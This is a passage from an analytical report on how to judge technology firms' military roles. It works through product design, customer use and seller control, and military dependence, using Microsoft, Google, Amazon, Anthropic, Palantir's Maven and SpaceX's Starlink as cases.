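The Army bought 5,000 headsets in 2022 and 5,000 of an improved version in 2023. The Congressional Research Service reports that early versions gave soldiers headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and that some users of commercial headsets have similar symptoms. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on headsets soldiers might not want to use, because it had not set suitable measures of whether they would accept them. Even at $81,000 each, the 10,000 headsets the Army ended up buying would have cost about $0.8 billion, less than 4% of the contract's ceiling.

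In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to transfer the contract to Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and the Army agreed in April. The Army also cancelled the next round of testing, and DOT&E says the Army doesn't intend to produce or field any version of IVAS. The Army later awarded $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up, to build prototypes of a successor.

Under the arrangement with Anduril, Microsoft would still manage the programme's cloud computing and AI, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Would Take Over Building Army’s IVAS Under New Arrangement With Microsoft*. Until April 2025, Microsoft was the lead contractor for a purpose-built combat system, and its headset sales easily met SIPRI's design test. After the transfer it supplied cloud services to another company's system, which SIPRI might not count. IVAS is good evidence that Microsoft once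 built military equipment but is no longer evidence that it does, so an old list of a firm's products can give the wrong answer.

### Google: from Project Maven to classified networks

Google's case began with a model configured for military data. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google helped to adapt image recognition for it. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and in 2018 Google said it would not seek further work on the project when its contract ended. (Palantir later took on Maven work.)

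In June 2018 Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop weapons, or any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping someone to injure them. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

The pledge set a design test ("principal purpose") and a use test ("implementation"). A general AI model would almost always pass the design test, because injuring people isn't its main purpose. The use test was broader and could have covered a version that the customer had set up to pick targets. The pledge therefore restricted configured and purpose-built products much more than Google's cloud or office software.

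Google removed the pledge in February 2025, citing global competition in AI and calling for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Its new principles call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. Critics could reasonably see the change as allowing products that Google had ruled out. But removing a ban doesn't show that a company has built anything, so the evidence has to come from the products.

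The prototype award came five months later. According to The Intercept, Google's agreement included briefing the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and running seminars on using it responsibly. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. Warren complained that the Pentagon had given almost no contract details beyond permission for "lawful operational use". The announcement shows that Google's product is meant for a separate environment, but The Intercept had yet to receive the classified-network contract when it published in September. There may therefore be a version of Gemini configured for military use that the public doesn't know about.

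Some employees left despite this uncertainty. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that around 600 employees reportedly opposed the classified deal and that the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned over it. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, also resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, resigned over current military contracts, not speculative fears about AI. Google says it reviews government contracts against its principles and gives staff ways to raise concerns.

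Google's public military products in late 2026 are mostly general models in secure settings, with contract terms that allow for more. By design alone, some are less military than its work on Maven, which adapted software to drone footage. But Maven was one project, while the same general model can now serve more than a million Pentagon staff and be used for any lawful purpose on classified networks. Judging only the product could therefore lead to the strange conclusion that Google has become less military since 2018.

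### Military money in civilian products

Military work can also shape a civilian product. If the Pentagon pays a firm to research lighter wings, the firm may use what it learns in an airliner. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States had subsidised Boeing's airliners, partly through research money from the Pentagon and NASA.

Under WTO rules, a subsidy is a government's financial contribution that benefits the recipient. Most subsidies break the rules only if they harm another member's industry. So it matters whether the Pentagon was buying research for itself or helping Boeing with Boeing's own work.

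The complaint covered support between 1989 and 2006. On 23 March 2012 the WTO adopted a final ruling that certain NASA and Pentagon research contracts and assistance agreements, along with tax breaks, had harmed Airbus (Hillman and Reynolds, 2020). Angeleska (2020) specifically names the Pentagon's "assistance instruments". Under these agreements an agency supports research and the firm often shares the cost, whereas under an ordinary procurement contract the agency buys the work it wants.

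The Third World Network (TWN) recorded that the EU then argued the United States had failed to comply, and again challenged NASA's aeronautics research and the Pentagon's research programme. In its *Appellee Submission of the United States* (2017), the US trade office (USTR) defended the panel's finding that the Pentagon had signed the procurement contracts "solely to meet military needs". The panels and the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed about how to treat contracts that were partly a purchase and partly a joint venture. It was also difficult to show that payments for military research had reached Boeing's civilian aircraft.

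The Appellate Body issued its compliance report in March 2019. In a triumphant press release quoted by TWN, the US government, a party to the dispute, said the only measure still breaking the rules was a Washington State tax break worth about $100 million a year. The result doesn't mean that the research was useless for airliners, or that none of the money was a subsidy. The WTO looked at what kind of deal each agency had made and whether the money had harmed Airbus, and never adopted a simple rule that dual-use research is either military or civilian.

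Suppose the Pentagon pays Boeing $100 million for wing research, and Boeing uses the results in an airliner that costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $40 billion of sales. The $100 million is military revenue, provided the research was specific to the military. The airliner is still a civilian product, and counting it as military would add $40 billion to Boeing's military revenue because of a payment equal to 1% of the development cost. The same reasoning applies if Google improves Gemini using Pentagon test data and then sells the better model to banks.

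Whether a firm benefits from calling its research military depends on the situation. The Munitions List covers electronic equipment in development with Pentagon funding, but not if the contract identifies it as intended for both civil and military applications. That wording helps a firm that wants to export. In a trade dispute like Boeing's, it could help the other side, because it suggests that the government was paying for a civilian product. A contract's description of its purpose is useful evidence, but it helps to check what the firm stood to gain from the wording.

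## Finding out how the military uses the product and who can stop it

SIPRI's definition and US export law both concern what a firm designed. They don't help much when an army buys an ordinary translation service and runs intercepted phone calls through it, because the seller designed nothing for the army even though its product is now part of an intelligence operation. To judge such a case, an outsider has to find out what the customer does with the product, how much the seller knows about that use, and whether the seller could stop it.

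### How an unchanged product joins an operation

The evidence about the Israeli military's use of American cloud services is unusually good because reporters obtained internal company records and interviewed people who worked with the systems. In *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the military collects phone calls, texts and audio messages, and uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate them. An Israeli intelligence officer said he then searched the text for useful patterns, such as people giving each other directions. Analysts can compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to work out where someone is.

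A call centre might buy every service that Azure provides in this process. Suppose Ashdown, the imaginary software firm, sells transcription and translation at one cent a minute. A bank sends it 100,000 customer calls a day, averaging three minutes each, and an army sends it the same number of intercepted calls of the same average length. Each pays $3,000 a day, and the two invoices look the same.

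The army searches its transcripts and picks out 500 calls a day. Its linguists have time to check 100 of them against the recordings, and the other 400 go forward with only a machine translation. If one translation in fifty contains a serious mistake, eight faulty reports a day reach the people who choose targets. Ashdown changed nothing and may never learn of it.

One intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the Israeli military says a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. The military also says that its analysts and senior officers examine each target independently, and that AI tools produce more targets "but not at the expense of accuracy". Neither account includes figures, so it's impossible to say how common the mistakes were.

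An army can also get a product without buying it from its maker. The Israeli military bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure, according to Mednick and colleagues. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which may well be true of its contracts, but the military was still using OpenAI's models.

### What to check

Four kinds of evidence help to show how much a seller knows and controls, and each can mislead.

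| What to check | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Acceptable-use rules, special agreements, clauses on ending the service | A ban on some use doesn't show that anyone enforces it |
| The seller's view of customer data | Who runs the servers, what the seller may open, what its billing records contain | "We found no misuse" may mean that nobody could look |
| Engineers working with the unit | Support hours, workshops, staff with security clearance | Hours show effort, not purpose |
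| Power to suspend the service | Past suspensions, and whether the service runs in the seller's data centres | A seller may be able to switch a service off but have signed away the right |

Contract terms can be unclear. Microsoft (2025) said that its rules forbid customers to use Azure or its AI tools to inflict "harm on individuals or organizations", or to affect people in a way that breaks the law. If the rules forbid all harm, a combat unit could hardly use Azure for combat. If they forbid only unlawful harm, they permit lawful attacks and add little to the law of war. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) read the rules the second way in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*.

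How much the seller can see depends mostly on where the product runs. Microsoft says it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. In its cloud, it says it doesn't open a customer's content in this kind of investigation. This is a privacy promise rather than a technical limit, and Microsoft's other customers have good reason to want it. Microsoft still knows from its business records how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services the customer has bought.

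Engineers are often the best clue to what a seller knows, because someone who helps a unit set up a system will usually learn what it is for. According to leaked records in +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, the Israeli defence ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft for $10 million between October 2023 and June 2024. That is roughly 13 engineers working full time for nine months. It is far more help than an ordinary customer gets with office software, but spread over dozens of units it would come to less than one engineer each. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) describes all 19,000 hours as support for intelligence units, which goes further than +972's account.

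Growth figures need similar care. Mednick and colleagues found that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine reported that monthly consumption of Azure's AI services rose 64-fold. The two may have used different measures or starting points. Both multiples are probably so large because usage started from a low level, since the army began buying OpenAI's GPT-4 model only in August 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers, which was already large, only doubled by July 2024.

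### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published its first report on the leaked records in January 2025, with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and The Guardian. According to the report, units throughout the Israeli military were Azure customers, including the corps of military lawyers and the Ofek unit, which manages the air force's databases of potential targets. Translation accounted for about half of the AI use and GPT-4 for about a quarter.

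The records didn't show what each unit did with these services. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet, and +972 took this as a sign of combat or intelligence use. That is a reasonable inference but not proof, because a military may also want to isolate its personnel files. Two sources in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, confirmed that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI for gathering intelligence.

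On 15 May, after the AP's investigation in February, Microsoft confirmed that it sold Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. It said it had also given Israel limited emergency support after October 2023 to help find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. According to Microsoft, an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

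Microsoft acknowledged in its statement that the reviews behind this finding couldn't cover the ministry's own servers or its work with other cloud providers. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but Microsoft didn't name the outside firm, publish its report or tell the AP whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, called the statement a publicity stunt. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the openness but said the statement was hard to reconcile with events on the ground.

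On 6 August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reported that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Satya Nadella in late 2021, and that Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, customised area of the cloud. Three intelligence sources said the recordings had helped officers plan air strikes in Gaza.

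The leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It wasn't clear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, or how much was audio. Sources described the project's goal as storing "a million calls an hour". At three minutes a call, that would be 50,000 hours of audio every hour, reaching 200 million hours in under six months. The project had been going for more than three years, so the unit probably recorded much less than its goal, deleted older calls or compressed them heavily.

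Microsoft said it had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services, that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. An intelligence source said managers at the Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Both accounts could be true if the subsidiary knew things that headquarters didn't. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

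On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, before the investigation was complete, the company's president announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy commitments. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

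Microsoft had found that the ministry was using storage and AI services in a way that fitted the allegations, but it had not listened to any calls, and Smith did not claim that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Press reports made the finding sound firmer. SecurityWeek reported that the review had determined that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, and Semafor reported something similar. Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, described the suspension as the first time since the war in Gaza began that an American technology company had cut off services to the Israeli military.

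In May 2026 Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, was leaving for a new career in technology and AI, and praised his results. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after global management investigated the office's work with the defence ministry. The Jerusalem Post's version of the story said that several managers in the office's governance department had also left and that Microsoft France had temporarily taken charge. No Azure for Apartheid told The National (2026) that Microsoft was trying to cover up its own actions.

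Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reported that Microsoft's leaders apparently feared other Israeli bodies were secretly breaking the company's terms while the local office ignored it. IHRB suggested that Israeli staff may have concealed information during the first review. Neither has published proof, but concealment would explain how a review that relied heavily on interviews could have cleared Microsoft.

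Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the matter in 2026. Covington's final findings matched those from September, and the ministry had been given a chance to show that its use of the disabled services followed the rules. The company promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It will also review how it handles security clearances abroad, which could matter a lot because an engineer with an Israeli clearance may be unable to tell headquarters what the work is for. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that nobody had examined the data and that the report omits the departures in Israel.

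The main claims now stand as follows.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The defence ministry bought Azure storage and AI | Microsoft confirms it | The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft on storage or processing |
| Microsoft engineers worked closely with military units | Leaked records and unnamed sources | Microsoft confirms selling professional services, and says its work with Unit 8200 concerned security |
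| Unit 8200 stored millions of civilians' calls on Azure | Leaked documents and unnamed sources, partly supported by Microsoft's review | Microsoft says it didn't know, and it has not opened the data |
| Officers used the calls to plan air strikes | Three unnamed intelligence sources | The military says it follows international law; Microsoft found no evidence of harm in its first review, before this report |
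| Nadella supported a surveillance project | Leaked documents and unnamed sources | Microsoft says this is false |

The defence ministry's contract, at about $44 million a year, was only 0.016% of Microsoft's revenue. In documents from 2023, Microsoft predicted that Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Someone who looked only at the military share of revenue would have missed the business that caused the greatest dispute.

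### Project Nimbus

Microsoft could suspend services to the Israeli ministry because it had sold them on ordinary commercial terms. Google and Amazon agreed to different terms in 2021, when they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Microsoft had also bid for. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract prevents both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies.

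If that is accurate, Google couldn't do what Microsoft did without breaching its contract, even if it found the same evidence. The companies could still have rules on acceptable use, but they couldn't enforce them in the usual way, by cutting the customer off. A seller in that position would have to rely on persuasion or a court order, or breach the contract and accept the consequences.

Israel had reasons to want such a clause. In 2022 its justice ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services, according to documents that +972 obtained. Microsoft also stored the military's data in the Netherlands, where European regulators and courts can act, while Ynet reports that the Nimbus servers are in Israel. A government, as well as the seller, may therefore be able to stop a service, and a customer can reduce the risk of either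 doing so when it negotiates the contract.

Google says Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That describes the contract's purpose without limiting what the customer can do. A service intended for tax offices and schools can still be available to an air force. Google's statement would be much stronger evidence if the contract also prohibited such work.

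It is also unclear how much of the military's cloud use comes under Nimbus. Mednick and colleagues reported that Google and Amazon serve the military through Nimbus, while Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* described the military's cloud system as separate from it. A leaked document about an Israeli unit using Amazon therefore may not be evidence of Nimbus's terms.

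The latest example is Amazon. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* recounts a Guardian report of 16 November 2026 that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. The military wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, a face recognition tool that Amazon sells to customers generally. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents don't establish how accurate a match had to be, whether a person checked it, or whether a match led to any particular arrest.

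In *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool*, written for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, Truzman (2026) complained that the newspaper never told readers what the tool can and can't do. The objection is fair, because uploading photographs isn't the same as identifying people reliably. But if the documents are genuine, the upload alone shows that an ordinary commercial tool had become part of military work.

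Amazon said that it can't see what customers run on its services. But Microsoft, in its own review, found evidence in its business records without opening a customer's files. Amazon could presumably check whether an account had paid for millions of image analyses, although that wouldn't reveal whose faces were in the images.

The photographs came from a military department called Rolling Stone. In January 2025, +972 had reported that a system of the same name, which the army uses to manage the Palestinian population registry, ran on Azure. If these are parts of the same operation, it used the clouds of two competing American companies, and neither could have ended it by withdrawing alone.

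### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Critics wanted Microsoft to use its control sooner, whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, insisted on limits that its military customer wouldn't accept. Anthropic was one of the four companies that won the Pentagon's AI awards in July 2025, and IHRB reports that its model also reached military users through Palantir's Maven platform.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused two days later.

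On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. IHRB describes this as the first such designation of an American company and reports that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Microsoft had its own reasons to care about the outcome, because it had used its terms of service against a defence ministry five months earlier.

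Microsoft prohibits the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, while Anthropic's restriction, as the opinion describes it, protected only Americans. An intelligence agency that recorded millions of foreigners' calls would have broken Microsoft's rule but not necessarily Anthropic's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The company also said that the rules needed to make such uses comply with international law didn't yet exist. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) approves of the Pentagon's main argument, that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Both positions are coherent, since a developer may know better than its customer how its model fails, and a commander can't plan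 around a tool whose maker may object to the plan.

The Pentagon could have addressed its concern about its own contracts by refusing to buy from Anthropic. The designation also covered contractors' use of Claude in their work on Pentagon systems. Including that work is easier to justify if the model itself was a risk than if the dispute was only about contract terms.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a national security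 risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of the danger. The company was weighing its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California one. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

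The two rulings may be less contradictory than Anthropic suggests. They concern different laws, and officials could have both a real security worry and a wish to punish a critic. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the same court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the September ruling stands until the court acts.

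### Whether control makes the seller responsible

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared Microsoft's May 2025 statement to a tank maker telling a country what it may use its tanks for. Nobody expects a tank maker to stop a tank after delivery. Cloud services are different because the provider supplies them continuously and can usually stop. Critics therefore argue that a provider that could end a harmful use and doesn't is more responsible for it than a tank maker would be.

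Control is a weak basis for blame when the seller does not know how its product is used, and Microsoft says it did not know about the surveillance. But if ignorance is a complete excuse, sellers have a reason not to look. A sensible middle position is that a seller is responsible for what it could reasonably have learned from its own records and engineers. By that standard, Microsoft's responsibility depends on whether the staff who worked with Unit 8200 knew about the recordings and whether headquarters asked them, not on whether anyone opened the files.

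The reply is that control also lets a seller refuse, so blaming sellers for having it would encourage them to give it up. Nimbus shows where that could lead, because a seller can point to its contract and say that it has no choice. That excuse is weak, though, because the companies chose to sign. If a firm gives up the power to stop a customer that is likely to fight wars, it makes sense to judge that decision when the firm signs, and not only when something goes wrong. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, as IHRB explains them, also expect a company without enough leverage to prevent harm to consider ending the relationship.

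Refusing service may achieve less than its supporters hope. Microsoft's summary mentions public reports that the ministry planned to move its data to a competitor, so the work may have continued without Microsoft after the suspension. Someone who cares about complicity will still think the suspension worthwhile, but someone who cares only about the Palestinians under surveillance may see little gain.

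Another objection to letting sellers control military use is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Nadella argued in 2019 that a company shouldn't withhold technology from elected institutions, and the Pentagon made a stronger version of that argument against Anthropic. But a private firm is normally free to decide what it sells, and a contract that permits "any lawful use" lets the government judge its own conduct unless a court intervenes. The objection is strongest when a seller imposes new limits during an operation that already relies on its product, and weakest when the limits were in the contract from the start, as Anthropic's were.

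Control over how the military uses a product is much better evidence of a firm's responsibility than of whether it is a defence contractor. If control made a firm a defence contractor, Microsoft would qualify more easily than Boeing, which has little say over where the Air Force flies its tankers. Lack of control doesn't settle the question either, since arms makers and shops that sell spreadsheets both normally lack it. Evidence of use is more helpful, provided it is about the specific product or service. On the available evidence, the storage that Microsoft disabled was serving an intelligence operation, while the same ministry's word processors may have been used only for tasks such as writing letters.

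## Judging how much the military depends on the firm

A firm that can stop a service has much less power over a military that can replace it. When Microsoft cut off some of the services used in an Israeli intelligence operation, the defence ministry reportedly planned to move its data to another cloud company.

The vague phrase "strategic importance" covers four questions that an outsider can investigate. The first is which operations would stop without the firm, and the best evidence is outages and past disputes. The second is how many other suppliers could do the work, which records of bids help to answer. The third is how long a replacement would take, and the time that earlier changes of supplier took is a useful guide. The last and hardest is who holds the data and the skills, because an army can own all its data and still rely on the supplier's engineers to make sense of it.

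The danger period is the time needed to replace the firm minus the time the military can manage without it. The imaginary bootmaker earned 80% of its revenue from an army, but losing the firm would do no harm if the army had nine months of boots in its warehouses and rival factories could take over in four. The imaginary software group earned 1% of its revenue from the same army, but its cloud might run the army's supply system. If the army could manage on paper for two weeks and moving to another cloud would take 14 months, the danger period would be more than 13 months.

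The military depends on a firm to the extent that it lacks alternatives. The military share of the firm's revenue doesn't measure this, because it only compares military payments with the firm's other sales. A supplier with a billion civilian customers may be harder to replace than a specialist arms firm, because those customers paid for a product that no defence budget would have covered.

### Maven after Google

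Project Maven continued after Google left it in 2018. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with several technology companies to develop what became the Maven Smart System, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Palantir now supplies the system to the Pentagon by subscription.

The early project picked out objects in drone footage. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the current system also combines many sources of data on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends which available weapon to use. It can cut the time between spotting something and firing at it from hours to minutes.

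The system spread quickly. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to give thousands of users access at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, and officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected a large rise in demand over the next four years. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*).

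The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It also cites another official who said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000.

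These figures show heavy use, but not that the campaign would have been impossible without Maven. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied aircraft dropped about 29,000 bombs and missiles in a month without it. Staff numbers are better evidence of dependence. CSET reported that in exercises about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in 2003. Exercises are easier than war, so the comparison may overstate what the software can do. But if it is even roughly right, an army that lost Maven would have to find hundreds of trained people it no longer employs for the job.

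HigherGov, a contract database, lists $328.9 million of obligations, about a quarter of the contract's $1.275 billion ceiling. Over two and a half years, that averages roughly $130 million a year, or only 3% of Palantir's 2025 revenue.

### Could the Pentagon replace Maven?

The Pentagon is deliberately making itself more dependent on Palantir. In a letter of 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Palantir's Maven a "programme of record" by the end of September, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Feinberg wanted "stable, long-term funding", according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. With each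 system it retires, the Pentagon could manage for less time without Palantir.

HigherGov's contract record shows that the Army received only one bid in 2024, but also that it asked for only one. The single bid therefore doesn't establish that nobody else could do the work. Rivals may have existed but never had the chance to compete that the Army gave Raytheon in 2018.

Retraining the users wouldn't take long. The Army is developing a standard eight-hour course (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). At that length, teaching 100,000 people a rival system would take 800,000 hours in total, or one working day each. Connecting the new system to all the military's data and getting security approval would take much longer. As a rough guide, NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, and it was fully approved for operations on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan,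 *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). That took 15 months, even though the product already existed. The Army also took about a year to choose between Palantir and Raytheon. Together, the two steps suggest that an orderly replacement would take a little over two years, though a government in a hurry could skip the competition.

Parts of the system can change faster. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's Claude out of its systems in March 2026, and in October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had a reason to say this, since customers worry less about a platform with interchangeable parts. If his account is right, the Pentagon depended very little on Claude and much more on Palantir, because the swap took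 place on Palantir's platform.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that some sources questioned the system's early impact. Foreign governments seem less doubtful. In December 2026 Poland signed a $300 million deal to bring Palantir's software into every branch of its armed forces (Udinmwen, 2026, *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*), although European governments have been looking for ways to rely less on American defence technology.

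### SpaceX in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. A cyberattack had just disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's forces were using, and the first Starlink terminals arrived days later. Units use them to reach headquarters from the trenches and to send live video from drones.

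Interruptions to Starlink have shown which military operations depend on it. Reuters reported in 2025 that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. An undisputed outage occurred on 24 July 2025, when a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service had failed along the whole front. In February 2026 SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to approved terminals, and Ukrainian officials said this had cut off Russian units using smuggled ones.

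Musk claimed in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned off Starlink, and added that he never would. The outages make this more believable than most suppliers' boasts. Ukraine's main alternative, the European operator Eutelsat, had about 650 satellites in low orbit, compared with Starlink's 7,000. Eutelsat's chief executive admitted that it couldn't take over all of Ukraine's connections.

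Poland's foreign minister said his country paid about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, which is around 0.3% of the $15.5 billion or so in revenue that SpaceX expected in 2025. That share leaves out payments by other governments and SpaceX's large American military contracts. Still, Ukraine had almost no alternative to Starlink, so a military can depend heavily on a firm that gets only a small share of its revenue from serving it.

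The table applies the four questions to SpaceX and this report's four example firms. The replacement times are rough judgements, except Boeing's, which is the time from the KC-46A contract to the first delivery.

| Firm and product | What would stop | Other suppliers | Time to replace | Who holds the data and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Maven | Fast targeting and the shared map | A few, untested at this size | About two years | The military has the data, Palantir the software that links it |
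| SpaceX, Starlink in Ukraine | Drone video and front-line communications | One, much smaller | Years | SpaceX runs the satellites |
| Microsoft, office software | Email, documents and staff sign-in | Google, among others | A year or more | The military has the files, Microsoft runs the service |
| Google, Gemini on the Pentagon's portal | Some office work | Grok and ChatGPT, on the same portal | Days | The military has the files, and few special skills are involved |
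| Boeing, KC-46A | Little at first, then more as spare parts run out | Airbus | About eight years | Air Force crews fly the planes, Boeing holds the designs |

Gemini reached more Pentagon staff than Maven did, but the Pentagon could lose Gemini with little trouble because staff could easily switch to a substitute. User numbers are a poor measure of dependence in such cases.

The military probably accounted for about 1% of Microsoft's revenue at most, but the Pentagon would find it much harder to do without Microsoft than without Gemini. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the expertise to check their work. Microsoft said it would stop. The Pentagon owned the data, but it didn't notice who was maintaining the systems because it had too few people with the necessary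 skills.

### How Washington identifies a Chinese military company

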